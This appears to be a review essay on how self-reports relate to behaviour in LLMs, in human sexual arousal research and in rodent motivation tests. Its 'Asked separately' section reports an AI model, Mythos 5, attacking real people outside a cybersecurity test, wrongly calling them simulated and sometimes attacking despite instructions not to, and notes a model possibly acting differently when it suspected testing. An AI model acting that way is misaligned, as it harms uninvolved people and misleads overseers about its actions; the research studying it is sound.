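*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers as *The Personality Illusion*, followed up their suspicion that the Big Five was part of the problem. It gave 11 models the same four tasks, but added questions based on the Theory of Planned Behaviour, which predicts an action from a person's attitudes and intentions towards that action. For example, a question might ask whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in the card game, rather than whether it is cautious in general. In people,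 intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

They ran each model with the questions and the task in the same conversation, and again with them in separate conversations. The last column of the table shows how well behaviour correlated between the two arrangements.

| Task | Report and behaviour, same conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two arrangements |
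|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The narrow questions predicted behavior much better than the broad ones. Even within the same conversation, answers to the broad Big Five questions correlated with honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking at no more than 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

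The sycophancy result shows why a correlation within one conversation can mislead. The questions described a way of behaving, and models tend to adopt a policy when asked to evaluate it. In a new conversation the description was gone, the behaviour changed, and the correlation vanished. No questionnaire could have done better, because a model's sycophancy in one arrangement was unrelated to its sycophancy in the other. Honesty was more stable. Self-reports about honesty correlated at 0.81 across the two arrangements, so the highest correlation one could expect under Spearman's formula is roughly √(0.81 × 0.45), or 0.60. The observed correlation of 0.53 is close to that.

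For social bias, the relationship between report and behavior is strong and stable but negative. When a model reported a firmer intention to avoid bias, its answers were more stereotyped, so taking the reports at face value would have led to worse predictions than ignoring them.

When self-reports and behaviour were measured in separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clear positive correlation between the two overall, of 0.65 and 0.66. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, which had the best result in *The Personality Illusion*, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Personas made self-reports more consistent across conversations, but did not restore the correlation with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

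Even narrow questions may not predict behavior well if they ask about general tendencies. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. He put each item to 25 models 30 times, and recruited 151 people to rate samples of the models' ordinary answers. This allowed him to compare models with one another, which the earlier study largely did not do. The average correlation between self-report and human rating was 0.09. The models did differ in ways that observers could see, since human ratings correlated at 0.51 with ratings by other AI models.

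People rated caution more reliably than any other trait, but their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-reports. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Wordiness was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, although with only 25 models the uncertainty range was −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras suggests that post-training may put more weight on sounding careful than on sounding brief, so models call themselves careful however they behave.

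*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that almost all models rate themselves as knowledgeable and competent, though they still state falsehoods with confidence. Because these ratings are nearly the same for every model, they can't help anyone choose between models.

Contreras also found that models' self-reports of responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. Models may share an idea of what a good assistant looks like, so agreement between a model's self-report and an AI judge's rating is weak evidence about the model's behaviour.

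Self-reports have predicted behaviour when the question was about a particular behaviour and that behaviour stayed much the same from one conversation to the next. Fine-tuning on a single habit meets both conditions, and it also creates large differences between models that self-reports can reflect. An ordinary chatbot answering a general questionnaire usually has none of these advantages. Even a narrow question can produce a correlation with the wrong sign, as it did for social bias, so each kind of question needs checking against behaviour before anyone relies on it.

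### Asked separately

The behaviour in these experiments is brief and harmless. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes a more serious case. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test, though no harm resulted. During the attempt, the model wrongly stated that these people were simulated.

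Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation in a simulation with no internet access. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its work so far, each indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the target and the limits of the test.

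After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, possibly in part because it more often suspected that it was being tested.

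Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Models may also never think about the harm in the middle of a task, whereas a direct question forces them to consider it. Depending on the model, the written reasoning included explicit thought about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack.

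## Bodily sexual response and reported arousal

The Mythos 5 simulations compared what a model said with what it did at the same point in a task. Sex researchers can make a similar comparison in people by showing a volunteer a sexual film, recording their genital response and asking how aroused they feel. Volunteers usually report their arousal during the film or just after it, so forgetting can't explain much of the disagreement between the report and the genital response.

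### How the instruments work

Penile plethysmography measures erection, often with a thin, mercury-filled rubber loop around the penis. The loop's electrical resistance rises as it stretches, and researchers convert the signal into millimetres of circumference. Some researchers instead place a sealed cylinder over the penis and measure how much gas the erection displaces. The two methods agree closely when the penis's circumference changes by at least 2.5 millimetres.

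Vaginal photoplethysmography uses a tampon-sized probe that shines light on the vaginal wall and measures how much is reflected, which depends on the amount of blood in the tissue. The signal has a slow part, vaginal blood volume, which follows the gradual pooling of blood, and a fast part, vaginal pulse amplitude, which is the size of the change with each heartbeat. Most researchers report pulse amplitude because it rises only in response to sexual material, while blood volume seems to rise with anxiety too.

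Erections are measured in millimetres, which are comparable across men, and a full erection provides a natural maximum. Vaginal pulse amplitude is measured in millivolts, which do not correspond to any known amount of blood, and nobody knows whether women have a maximum response. A woman with a reading of 0.12 has not necessarily responded twice as much as a woman with a reading of 0.06. For this reason, researchers often express each woman's response as a percentage change from her own resting level, or compare it with her responses to other films.

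### From recordings to a correlation

Concordance is an ordinary correlation:

r = covariance of ratings and responses ÷ (standard deviation of ratings × standard deviation of responses)

The covariance is positive when above-average ratings tend to go with above-average responses. The numbers can come from one person measured many times or from many people measured once each.

In *Interoception and sexual response in women with low sexual desire*, Velten and Brotto (2017) calculated the correlation between reported arousal and genital response within each person. Their 52 participants had sought treatment for problems with desire or arousal. While watching a ten-minute erotic film, each woman reported her arousal by sliding a computer mouse along a track from −2 (turned off) to 7 (as aroused as possible), and a probe recorded her genital pulse amplitude. The researchers compared the two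 measures across 20 half-minute segments of the film. The average correlation was 0.27, but individual correlations ranged from −0.80, where reported arousal tended to fall as genital response rose, to 0.95, where it closely followed genital response.

In a correlation between people, each person contributes one pair of numbers, such as her rating of a film and her average response to it. Differences in how people use the rating scale can distort this correlation, since one woman's 5 may be another's 7. For women, the problem with millivolts also distorts it.

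### What 132 studies found

*Agreement of self-reported and genital measures of sexual arousal in men and women* (Chivers, Seto and colleagues, 2010) pooled 132 laboratory studies published between 1969 and 2007, with 2,505 women and 1,918 men. The average correlation between the two measures was 0.66 for men (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.75) and 0.26 for women (0.21 to 0.32). Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 44% for men and 7% for women.

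The table shows how the averages varied with study methods. All rows after the first two exclude clinical patients and experiments that manipulated anything other than the sexual material. The last four rows use correlations between people.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Studies that tested both sexes | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Correlations within each person | 0.91 | 0.43 |
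| Correlations between people | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| One kind of sexual material | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Varied sexual material | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Rating after each film | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Rating during the film | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Men had the higher average in every row, but the gap was much smaller in the 13 studies that tested both sexes. Those studies mostly used the same procedure for men and women, so part of the overall gap probably comes from differences between studies of men and studies of women.

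The gap between men's and women's concordance was smaller and no longer statistically significant in experiments that used varied sexual material or had people rate their arousal during the film. Varied material was associated with higher concordance in women but not in men. When people gave ratings during the film, men's concordance was lower, while women's hardly differed. Chivers and colleagues suggest that the rating task distracts men and weakens their erections without changing how aroused they feel.

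Neither result is very secure. Women saw varied material in only six samples, and men rated their arousal during the film in only three studies. Chivers and colleagues tested so many features that they expected one of the two findings to be due to chance.

They also found no published figures for the test–retest reliability of the ratings. Without those, nobody could use Spearman's formula to work out how much of the gap was noise.

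### Why similar films hide agreement

The correlation between two measures depends on both how closely they match and how much they vary. Suppose a woman watches four films and rates her arousal from 0 to 10, and a researcher converts her genital response to the same scale. The table shows possible results for four very different films and for four similar ones.

| Films | Ratings | Genital responses | Correlation |
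|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 8 | 0.96 |
| Similar | 7, 7, 8, 8 | 8, 7, 7, 8 | 0 |

The mismatches are the same in both rows. The response is one point above the rating for the first film, one point below it for the third, and equal to it for the other two. These mismatches are small relative to the six-point range of ratings for the varied films, but they eliminate the correlation for the similar films, whose ratings differ by only one point. If every rating and response were 8, the measures would match perfectly, but the correlation could not be calculated because the standard deviations would be zero.

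Real experiments show a similar effect. Suschinsky, Lalumière and Chivers reported in 2009 that concordance was 0.29 in women and 0.60 in men when they counted only sexual films. When they also included non-sexual films, concordance was 0.48 in women and 0.53 in men, and the sex difference was no longer significant.

Adding films of landscapes mostly tests whether both measures distinguish pornography from landscapes, which is a much easier test than whether they rank two sexual films in the same order. The right choice of films depends on the research question, so it would be a mistake to treat 0.48 as the true figure for women.

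Later experiments also found closer agreement between bodily response and reported arousal in men than in women. *Genital and Subjective Sexual Arousal in Androphilic Women and Gynephilic Men* (2024) used films of people and of animals mating, and found correlations of 0.57 in men and 0.43 in women. *Breath chemical markers of sexual arousal in humans* (2022) measured agreement during a single sexual clip and found a clear correlation only in men, of about 0.85.

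Restricted range can't explain the whole sex difference. It should also lower men's correlations, but in the meta-analysis men had about the same concordance whether or not the material varied. Chivers and colleagues suggest that women may rely more on what they are watching to judge how aroused they are. If so, varied films would give them more information for that judgment.

### Which part of the response the device records

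The standard instruments measure erection in men, which is a change in the size of an external organ, and vaginal blood flow in women, which a woman may not be able to feel. Some of the low concordance between women's measured and reported arousal could come from recording a part of the response that has little to do with what they notice.

Thermography, which measures genital temperature and can be used on both sexes, gives some support to this idea. In the meta-analysis, women's concordance was 0.55 with temperature measures and 0.27 with pulse amplitude. Three studies measured temperature in both sexes, and the correlations for men and women were 0.71 and 0.60 in one, 0.73 and 0.70 in another, and 0.31 and 0.63 in the third. The evidence is thin, since the 0.55 figure comes from only 97 women. At least one of the three studies also included non-sexual films in its calculation, which tends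 to raise concordance.

*Mining the Gaps* (Diamond, 2026), a more recent review of the field, likewise cites several studies in which women's reported arousal agreed better with vaginal lubrication and the temperature of the vulva than with vaginal blood flow. A woman's reported arousal can therefore agree poorly with one bodily measure and better with another during the same film. The choice of device probably explains much of the gap.

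### What people can feel

A related explanation is that men get better feedback from their bodies, because a woman's response is mostly hidden. A man can see his erection and feel it press against his clothes, and years of this may teach him to connect the physical change with the feeling of arousal.

Directing women's attention to their genitals doesn't seem to help, though it should if this were the main reason. In the meta-analysis, men were more accurate when they rated their genital sensations (a correlation of 0.79) than when they rated how aroused they felt (0.69). Women were less accurate when they rated their genital sensations (0.20) than when they rated how aroused they felt (0.31). In a small experiment from 1978, even giving women accurate information about their vaginal blood flow did not produce a significant correlation. Men's accuracy doesn't depend much on seeing their erections,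 since they estimated them about as well when researchers blocked their view.

Some researchers suspect that men sense their own bodies better in general, because men are slightly better at counting their heartbeats without taking their pulse. But Velten and Brotto found no relationship between women's accuracy on this task and their sexual concordance. On a questionnaire about body awareness, five kinds of awareness were associated with lower concordance and one with higher. Diamond cites other studies in which women who said they were more aware of their bodies showed higher concordance, especially when told to concentrate on bodily cues. Sensory feedback may contribute to the sex difference in concordance, but the direct tests give this idea little support.

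### Edited reports

Women might also notice their arousal and not admit it. This would not necessarily lower concordance, because subtracting two points from every rating leaves the correlation with bodily response unchanged. Underreporting lowers the correlation within one woman's data only when it is uneven, for example if she admits to mild arousal but hides strong arousal. It can also lower the correlation across women if some underreport more than others.

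Suschinsky and colleagues tested this by combining genital recordings with the fake lie detector. They showed a sexually explicit film to 47 women and 50 men, and also recorded their heart rate and skin conductance. Half the participants believed that these additional readings would reveal whether they were reporting their arousal truthfully. The others were told that the readings were part of a full record of sexual response. Women who believed that their honesty was being checked had significantly higher concordance than the other women, but this belief made no difference among men.

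This experiment is the best evidence that social pressure causes part of the sex difference, because the researchers changed the pressure and left the film and the sensors the same. The size of the effect is uncertain because each condition had only about two dozen women. The lie detector may also have made women pay closer attention to their feelings, which would raise concordance even if they were no more honest.

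Other attempts to find an effect of social pressure have mostly failed. Diamond lists studies in which concordance was unrelated to women's scores for social desirability, impression management or sexual inhibition. Both sets of results could be true if most women edit their reports a little in a laboratory, whatever their general tendency to please others. Comparing women's questionnaire scores would not reveal a pressure that affects nearly all of them.

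### A response that does not depend on desire

The remaining explanation is that vaginal blood flow increases automatically when a woman encounters something sexual, whether or not she likes it. The blood flow produces lubrication, which makes injury during penetration less likely. Chivers and colleagues suggest that women who responded this way had an evolutionary advantage because they suffered fewer injuries and infections from unexpected or unwanted sex.

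Several findings fit this account. Heterosexual women typically show genital responses to films of women as well as men, often with little or no reported arousal. Their genitals also respond to depictions of sexual threat. In one experiment, women were worse than men at suppressing their genital response when asked to. In trials, drugs such as sildenafil (Viagra) have generally increased women's genital responses without making the women feel more aroused.

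However, the response depends on more than whether the material is sexual. In the 2024 experiment with animal films, women responded genitally to humans having sex but not to other species. Fleischman, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *Disgust versus Lust*, found that women who looked at disgusting pictures before an erotic film had weaker genital responses than women who had seen frightening pictures or neither kind. They also describe earlier work in which an anxiety-inducing film increased women's genital response to the erotic film that followed, while the women reported less arousal than usual. Emotions affect the genital response, but not always in the same direction as the feeling of arousal.

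Diamond describes a proposal by Chivers and Blumenstock that genital responses are partly learned from past pleasure. In the laboratory, heterosexual women show lower concordance between genital response and reported arousal than other women do. They are also less likely to have had consistently pleasurable sex with the partners they prefer. This history might explain the difference better than sexual orientation does. If so, an involuntary response can still depend on a person's past experience.

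The automatic account explains why a woman might respond genitally without feeling aroused. It does less to explain the opposite case, in which a woman reports arousal but the probe detects no change. The evolutionary part is also hard to test, since the same findings would be expected if women had learned to respond to sexual cues. Whatever the reason, there is strong evidence that genital response and desire do not always occur together.

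A genital response does not show that a person wants sex or has consented to it. Some women have reported genital responses and even orgasms during sexual assaults, and men can have erections without feeling aroused. The lack of a genital response doesn't prove a lack of desire either.

### The case of bisexual men

Researchers' trust in genital recordings led to a long dispute over whether bisexual men were right about their own attractions. In *Sexual arousal patterns of bisexual men*, Rieger, Chivers and Bailey (2005) showed films of men and films of women to 30 heterosexual, 33 bisexual and 38 homosexual men. The bisexual men reported arousal to both sexes, but most had strong genital responses to only one, usually men. The researchers concluded that male bisexuality was mainly a way of interpreting or reporting arousal, not a distinct pattern of genital response.

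Bailey told the press that in men "there's no hint that true bisexual arousal exists", according to a later LiveScience article. The New York Times ran the story under the headline "Straight, Gay or Lying?". His group then repeated the experiment with bisexual men who had had sexual and romantic relationships with both sexes, and this time found bisexual genital responses. *The Eyes Have It* (2012) found a similar result for pupil dilation. Bisexual men's pupils widened more than those of heterosexual or homosexual men in response to the sex they found less arousing.

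*Robust evidence for bisexual orientation among men* (Jabbour, Holmes and colleagues, 2020) pooled data on 606 men from eight American, British and Canadian studies. After exclusions, mainly for weak responses, 474 men remained in the main genital analyses. The men had rated themselves on the Kinsey scale, which runs from 0 (exclusively heterosexual) through 3 (equally attracted to both sexes) to 6 (exclusively homosexual).

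The researchers could not simply average the responses of the men in the middle of the scale. Suppose one man scores 8 for films of women and 0 for films of men, and another scores 0 and 8. Their averages are 4 and 4, which looks bisexual although neither man is. The researchers therefore worked out two numbers for each man separately:

minimum arousal = the smaller of his responses to women and to men

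arousal difference = |response to women − response to men|

Both men in the example have a minimum of 0 and a difference of 8. A man who scores 4 for each sex has a minimum of 4 and a difference of 0. If men who call themselves bisexual respond to both sexes, minimum arousal should rise towards the middle of the Kinsey scale and then fall. If they respond to only one sex, minimum arousal should stay flat across the scale.

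Minimum genital arousal rose and then fell across the Kinsey scale. Its correlation with the Kinsey score was 0.42 from 0 to 2 and −0.33 from 3 to 6. With 3 in the lower group instead, the correlations were 0.33 and −0.29. Jabbour and colleagues then ran 36 more tests on the genital data, for example by including the men previously excluded for weak responses or using unstandardised scores. All results went in the predicted direction, and only one narrowly missed statistical significance.

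The bisexual pattern was stronger in the men's reports than in their genital responses, with correlations of 0.65 and −0.54 for minimum reported arousal on the two sides of the scale. The genital correlations show that bisexual men as a group are more likely than other men to respond to both sexes, which agrees with what bisexual men report. The correlations are too modest to show that every man who calls himself bisexual responds this way.

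Diamond objects that even the research that supported bisexual men's reports used genital response to test whether they were right. Rieger and colleagues had assumed that when reported arousal and genital response disagreed, the men had either exaggerated their feelings or suppressed their erections. Diamond argues that both measures can be accurate because they record different things. A man who feels aroused by women but has little genital response to a particular film of them has not misreported his feelings, although his report may be a poor predictor of his genital response.

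## Effort and obstacles as measures of sexual motivation in rodents

A rat can't say how much it wants to mate, so researchers have to judge its sexual motivation from what it does. Watching a male and a female mate in a small cage is a limited measure, because they need little effort to reach each other and much of what follows is reflex. Effort tests put something between the animal and its partner, such as a lever or a barrier, and measure how much the animal will do to reach the partner.

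### Why mating is a poor measure

When a male rat mounts a receptive female, she arches her back and raises her rump, a posture called lordosis that makes penetration possible. Researchers usually report it as a percentage:

lordosis quotient = 100 × lordosis responses ÷ times the male mounted her

Heijkoop, Huijgens and Snoeren, in *Assessment of sexual behavior in rats*, describe several problems with the lordosis quotient. Lordosis is a hormone-dependent reflex, and an experimenter can trigger it by stroking a hormone-treated female's flanks. Wistar rats, a common laboratory strain, almost always score 100% after full hormone treatment, so the score can't show which of them is more motivated. The score also depends on whether the female can get away. Damage to the preoptic area, a brain region involved in mating, raised the quotient in a cage with no exit but impaired lordosis when females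 could leave the male.

Receptive females also hop, dart and wiggle their ears, which encourages the male to mount. Yoest, Cummings and Becker (2019), in *Ovarian Hormones Mediate Changes in Adaptive Choice and Motivation in Female Rats*, doubt that these movements measure motivation, because rubbing a hormone-treated female's rump can also produce them. Heijkoop and colleagues reply that a movement can be a reflex in one situation and still indicate motivation in another. They suggest that hopping and darting may show how willing a female is to continue mating rather than how much she wanted to start.

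Male behavior is also hard to interpret. A male that ejaculates after only a few mounts could be less interested than other males or more aroused. One that mounts quickly may be sexually motivated, but he may also be more active in general or have a better sense of smell.

### Grids and levers

One of the oldest tests of whether a rat will endure pain to reach a partner puts an electrified grid between them. Jenkins used this method in 1928. The rat gets a shock each time it crosses, and researchers usually count the crossings. Ventura-Aquino and Paredes (2023), in *Being friendly*, include grid-crossing among the methods that have shown that female rats seek out sex under the right conditions. The shock is clearly a deterrent, but the number of crossings also depends on how much it hurts, so a drug that dulled pain would make a rat cross more often for any reward.

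In 1961, Gordon Bermant trained female rats to press a lever that gave them access to a sexually experienced male. They pressed it again soonest after a mount without penetration, later after an intromission (a mount with penetration), and latest after an ejaculation. The females were willing to work for sex, and they also used the lever to space out the contacts.

A simple count of presses is hard to interpret if every press brings a male, because a female may press less often either because she wants him less or because she is recovering from the last contact. Yoest and colleagues avoided this problem with a fixed-interval schedule, in which a press brings the reward only after a set time has passed. Earlier presses have no effect, so their number shows how eager the rat is while it waits. When females could work for either a male or tasty food, hormone treatment made them choose the male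 more often. They also pressed more for the male and less for the food, which a general rise in activity could not explain.

Barry Everitt and his colleagues built a more elaborate version for males in the 1980s. A receptive female waited in a small box above the male's chamber. The male's presses earned brief flashes of a light that he had learned to associate with her, and eventually a trapdoor opened and let her in. The main measure was the number of presses in 15 minutes.

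The males needed 30 to 36 training sessions before they pressed at a steady rate, but after that their pressing depended on the reward. Well-fed males would not work for food but still worked for a female. Just after ejaculating, males worked less for a female but as hard as before for food.

When the researchers replaced the receptive female with an unreceptive one, the males kept pressing the lever at their old rate for several sessions. Signs of a decline, of more than half, appeared only in the sixth and seventh. Heijkoop and colleagues conclude that lever-pressing measures the expectation of a reward more than attraction to the partner present. They also note that a drug can change the rate of pressing by affecting memory, attention or movement.

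### Raising the price

A barrier needs much less training. Bai, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Complex motivated behaviors for natural rewards following a binge-like regimen of morphine*, put either a receptive female or another male behind wire mesh at one end of a chamber. The test male had to climb over a partition to get close. The partition started at 8 cm, and the researchers raised it by 2 cm whenever he climbed it three times within four minutes, up to 30 cm. His score was the greatest height he climbed. Males climbed higher for a female than for another male.

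In a second version, the males had to cross a board covered in pins. The pins became longer and the board higher as the test went on. Crossing was probably painful, and males that had received no drugs scored about the same for a female as for another male, although they had clearly preferred the female when reaching her took effort.

The researchers gave some males morphine for five days and tested them about a week later to see how morphine withdrawal affects motivation. The table compares these males with undrugged males when the partner was a receptive female.

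| Test | Males withdrawn from morphine |
|---|---|
| Free approach to the mesh | Sniffed at the female much less after the first ten minutes, while undrugged males kept on |
| Climbing a partition | No difference |
| Crossing pins | Much higher scores |
| Mating for an hour | Fewer ejaculations |

A researcher who used only one of these tests could have concluded that withdrawal weakens sexual motivation, strengthens it or has no effect on it, depending on the test. The groups were small, with no more than 16 males in each approach or obstacle test, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Withdrawal did not raise the males' scores in the test with pins when the partner was another male, so the result with the pins isn't simply due to the males minding pins less.

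### Letting the female set the pace

In a paced-mating test, a partition with small holes divides the cage. The female fits through the holes but the larger male does not, so she decides when to visit him and when to leave. Researchers record how often she leaves after each kind of contact and how long she takes to come back. As in Bermant's lever experiment, she waits longer to return after more intense contact.

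Some evidence suggests that the time a female takes to return to a male reflects her motivation. *What a Girl Wants* (Guarraci and Frohardt, 2019) reports that females given a choice of two males return faster to the one they prefer and spend more than twice as long with him. Control over the pace of mating also seems to matter to females. *Behavioral, Neural, and Molecular Mechanisms of Conditioned Mate Preference* (Quintana, Mac Cionnaith and Pfaus, 2022) describes experiments in which females came to prefer a place they associated with paced mating over one associated with unpaced mating. Other researchers have found that females can also come to prefer a place associated with unpaced mating, at least when they have breaks between contacts.

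Going through a hole takes very little effort, however, and the return time depends partly on the male. A female paired with a vigorous male gets more intense contact and so takes longer to return, even if she is as motivated as other females. Heijkoop and colleagues add that females often run around the cage after contact. A female that happens to run out through one hole and back through another gets a very short return time, whether or not she wants to mate.

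### Free choice between two animals

The approach test favoured by Anders Ågmo and his colleagues in Tromsø involves almost no cost. The rat moves freely for ten minutes or so in an oval arena, one metre by half a metre, with two small cages attached to the outside. One cage holds a possible mate and the other a social companion, such as a rat of the same sex. The test rat can see, hear and smell them through wire mesh but can't mate. A camera tracks how long it spends near each cage:

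preference score = time near the possible mate ÷ (time near the possible mate + time near the companion)

A score of 0.5 means no preference. *Modeling Human Sexual Motivation in Rodents* (Le Moëne and Ågmo, 2019) reports an average of 0.70 for intact males and 0.46 for castrated ones. Testosterone increased the time castrated males spent near the female but not the time they spent near the companion. Males that had just spent four hours with a receptive female showed no preference for a new one. The score therefore rises and falls when sexual motivation is expected to, but it doesn't show what the animal would give up to reach its partner.

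Guarraci and Frohardt found that females spend more time near a male behind mesh than near one they can mate with, partly because mating makes them withdraw for a while. Less time with a male therefore does not always mean less interest in him.

### What an effort test has to rule out

Rats are social animals, so a rat that climbs a barrier to reach a potential mate may only want company. Ventura-Aquino and Paredes describe an experiment in which receptive females ran down an alley just as fast to a sexually passive male as to an active one. The researchers concluded that the females were running for company. Comparing a rat's response to a mate with its response to a non-sexual companion separates sexual from social motivation, provided that the companion does not repel the rat. Ågmo checked this and found that males spent more time near two cages when one held another male than when both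 were empty.

The test also has to separate motivation from the ability to move. A drugged rat may stop climbing because its legs are weak, or visit a male more often because it is restless. To tell the difference, researchers can measure the distance it covers, test its movement separately, or see whether it also works less for food. Guarraci and colleagues gave females caffeine and found that visits to the male outpaced visits to another female, which restlessness alone would not explain. The approach test is less affected by these problems because it requires so little movement. *The elusive concept of sexual motivation* notes that drugs that block dopamine left females' approach to males unchanged, even at doses that strongly reduced their movement.

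Researchers also need to test several barrier heights to find where each male stops crossing. Suppose two males both cross an 8 cm barrier every time, but one gives up at 14 cm and the other at 26 cm. They would seem equally motivated if tested only at 8 cm, or only at 30 cm, where both would fail.

### When mating and motivation come apart

The strongest evidence that mating and the pursuit of a mate are partly separate comes from studies in which Everitt and his colleagues damaged small areas of male rats' brains. According to Yoest and colleagues, damage to the medial preoptic area stopped males from mating but did not change how much they pressed a lever to reach a female. Damage to the basolateral amygdala stopped the lever-pressing but left mating intact.

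The amygdala damage removed the pressing but spared mating, so mating is not simply the more delicate behaviour, the first to fail after any injury. The preoptic damage alone would have left that possibility open.

The lever test can't fully support Yoest and colleagues' conclusion that the preoptic area plays no part in male sexual motivation. Males kept pressing for several sessions when the female was unreceptive, so a male that can no longer mate might also press for a while out of habit. Pressing also depended heavily on the light that the males associated with the female, and fell when the researchers left it out, so damage to the amygdala may have weakened that association more than the wish for a female.

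In female rats, preoptic damage had nearly the opposite effect. Guarraci and Frohardt report that females with this damage spent less time with males, left them more often and returned more slowly, although their lordosis remained normal. This may be a real difference between the sexes, but the tests also differed. The males pressed a lever they had used for weeks, while the females responded to a male in front of them.

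Le Moëne and Ågmo describe a 2002 experiment in which Ågmo separated approach from mating without surgery. Males repeatedly mated to ejaculation with a female that smelled of fish oil, then received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes stomach ache and diarrhoea. Afterwards they neither approached nor mated with females with this smell. They approached unscented females as readily as before, but did not mate with them either.

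The males seem to have learned to avoid a particular smell at a distance and to avoid mating with any female. Ågmo's account in *Sexual Motivation (Desire)* mentions only that the female stopped attracting the males sexually and that they no longer mated with her. Their response to unscented females does not fit the simple loss of motivation that this account suggests. A researcher who watched only mating would have concluded that the males had lost interest in all females, while one who used only the approach test might have concluded that they avoided only the scented ones.

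A drug can also increase approach while reducing mating. RX 821002, which blocks one type of noradrenaline receptor, had this effect in rats.

Le Moëne and Ågmo found a similar result when they compared individual males. They gave up to 195 intact males an approach test followed immediately by a mating test. The correlations between the preference score and six measures of mating ranged from −0.15 to 0.06, and none was statistically significant. Yet castrated males as a group approached females less than intact males did and never mounted them.

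Le Moëne and Ågmo suggest that a male needs a certain level of motivation to mate, but that motivation above that level makes no difference. They compare this to testosterone, which male rats need to mate, though those with more of it don't mate more intensely. The correlations may also be low because the analysis left out males that never mounted, which restricted the range of scores, and because a score from one short test may be unreliable. Including castrated males would have raised the correlations, much as adding non-sexual films raised concordance in women.

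Lever-pressing, unlike approach, was correlated with mating performance. In Everitt's experiments, males that earned more flashes of the light also ejaculated sooner and after fewer intromissions once they reached the female. Approach and lever-pressing may therefore measure different motives, although both come before mating.

### Do mating tests miss the effects of antidepressants?

Many common antidepressants, including fluoxetine (Prozac) and paroxetine, are SSRIs, which can cause sexual problems in people. Yoest and colleagues cite work by Uphouse and others as evidence that lever tests of female rats detect this effect, which the usual counts of hopping and darting miss. If so, drug companies that relied on mating tests could overlook a side effect that matters to patients.

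Mating tests don't always miss the effect of fluoxetine. Le Moëne and Ågmo cite several experiments in which it reduced lordosis, hopping and darting in females. Paroxetine is a better example of a drug whose effect mating tests miss, because it reduced females' approach to males without affecting their mating. Another experiment found the reverse pattern, with fluoxetine reducing lordosis but not approach.

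Le Moëne and Ågmo report data from males that support the claim for approach tests. Daily fluoxetine reduced the time males spent near a receptive female, but not the time they spent near another male or the distance they moved. In mating tests, it had no significant effect on how soon or how often males penetrated the female or on how soon they ejaculated. But the mating results are weaker evidence than the clear effect on approach, because the mating tests could have missed a small effect.

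### From rats to people

In *Sexual Motivation (Desire)*, Ågmo argues that researchers who want to predict a drug's effect on human desire should study approach behavior in animals and stop relying on mating. Most of what rats do while mating is automatic, whereas people choose nearly everything they do during sex. Rats are also unlikely to change their approach behavior to suit social expectations, the way people adjust their answers to questionnaires. The table lists the drugs he cites in support.

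| Drug | Mating in rats | Approach in rats | Effect in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine | No effect in females | Reduced in females | More sexual problems, including lower motivation |
| Fluoxetine | No effect or slower ejaculation in males; less lordosis in females | Reduced | More sexual problems, perhaps lower motivation |
| Yohimbine | Not listed | Increased | Possibly higher motivation |

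Ågmo admits that the list is very short. Two of the three drugs are SSRIs, so they are hardly independent tests. Mating tests would often have given the right answer too, because fluoxetine reduced lordosis, and Quintana and colleagues note that yohimbine makes male rats mount more. Approach was clearly a better predictor than mating only for paroxetine.

The last column is also a problem for Ågmo, who considers self-reports unsuitable for measuring human sexual motivation and prefers genital responses. Much of the agreement disappears on that measure. According to Le Moëne and Ågmo, fluoxetine did not change healthy young men's erections in response to erotic films, and yohimbine did not change women's vaginal responses. Ågmo has to trust what people said about their motivation over how their bodies responded if he wants to keep the drugs in his table as evidence.

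His criticism of mating tests is better supported. Flibanserin, a drug for low desire in women, made female rats hop and dart more, but its benefit to women is small at best. Bremelanotide, another such drug, had a similar effect on female rats but did not change mating in female hamsters. If a result doesn't carry over from one rodent to another, there is little reason to expect it in people. Nobody knows whether approach tests would have done better, because the early animal studies of these two drugs did not include them.

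Rats and people also differ in more basic ways. Male rats mate in short bursts separated by longer breaks and usually ejaculate several times, while people mate without these breaks and most couples stop after the man's first ejaculation. Rats need to smell a partner, and also see or hear it, to be attracted, whereas people respond mainly to sight and sound and can become aroused by imagination alone. People also have sex for reasons largely unrelated to sexual motivation, such as money or the good of a relationship, so how often they have sex is no better a guide to their motivation than mating is in rats.

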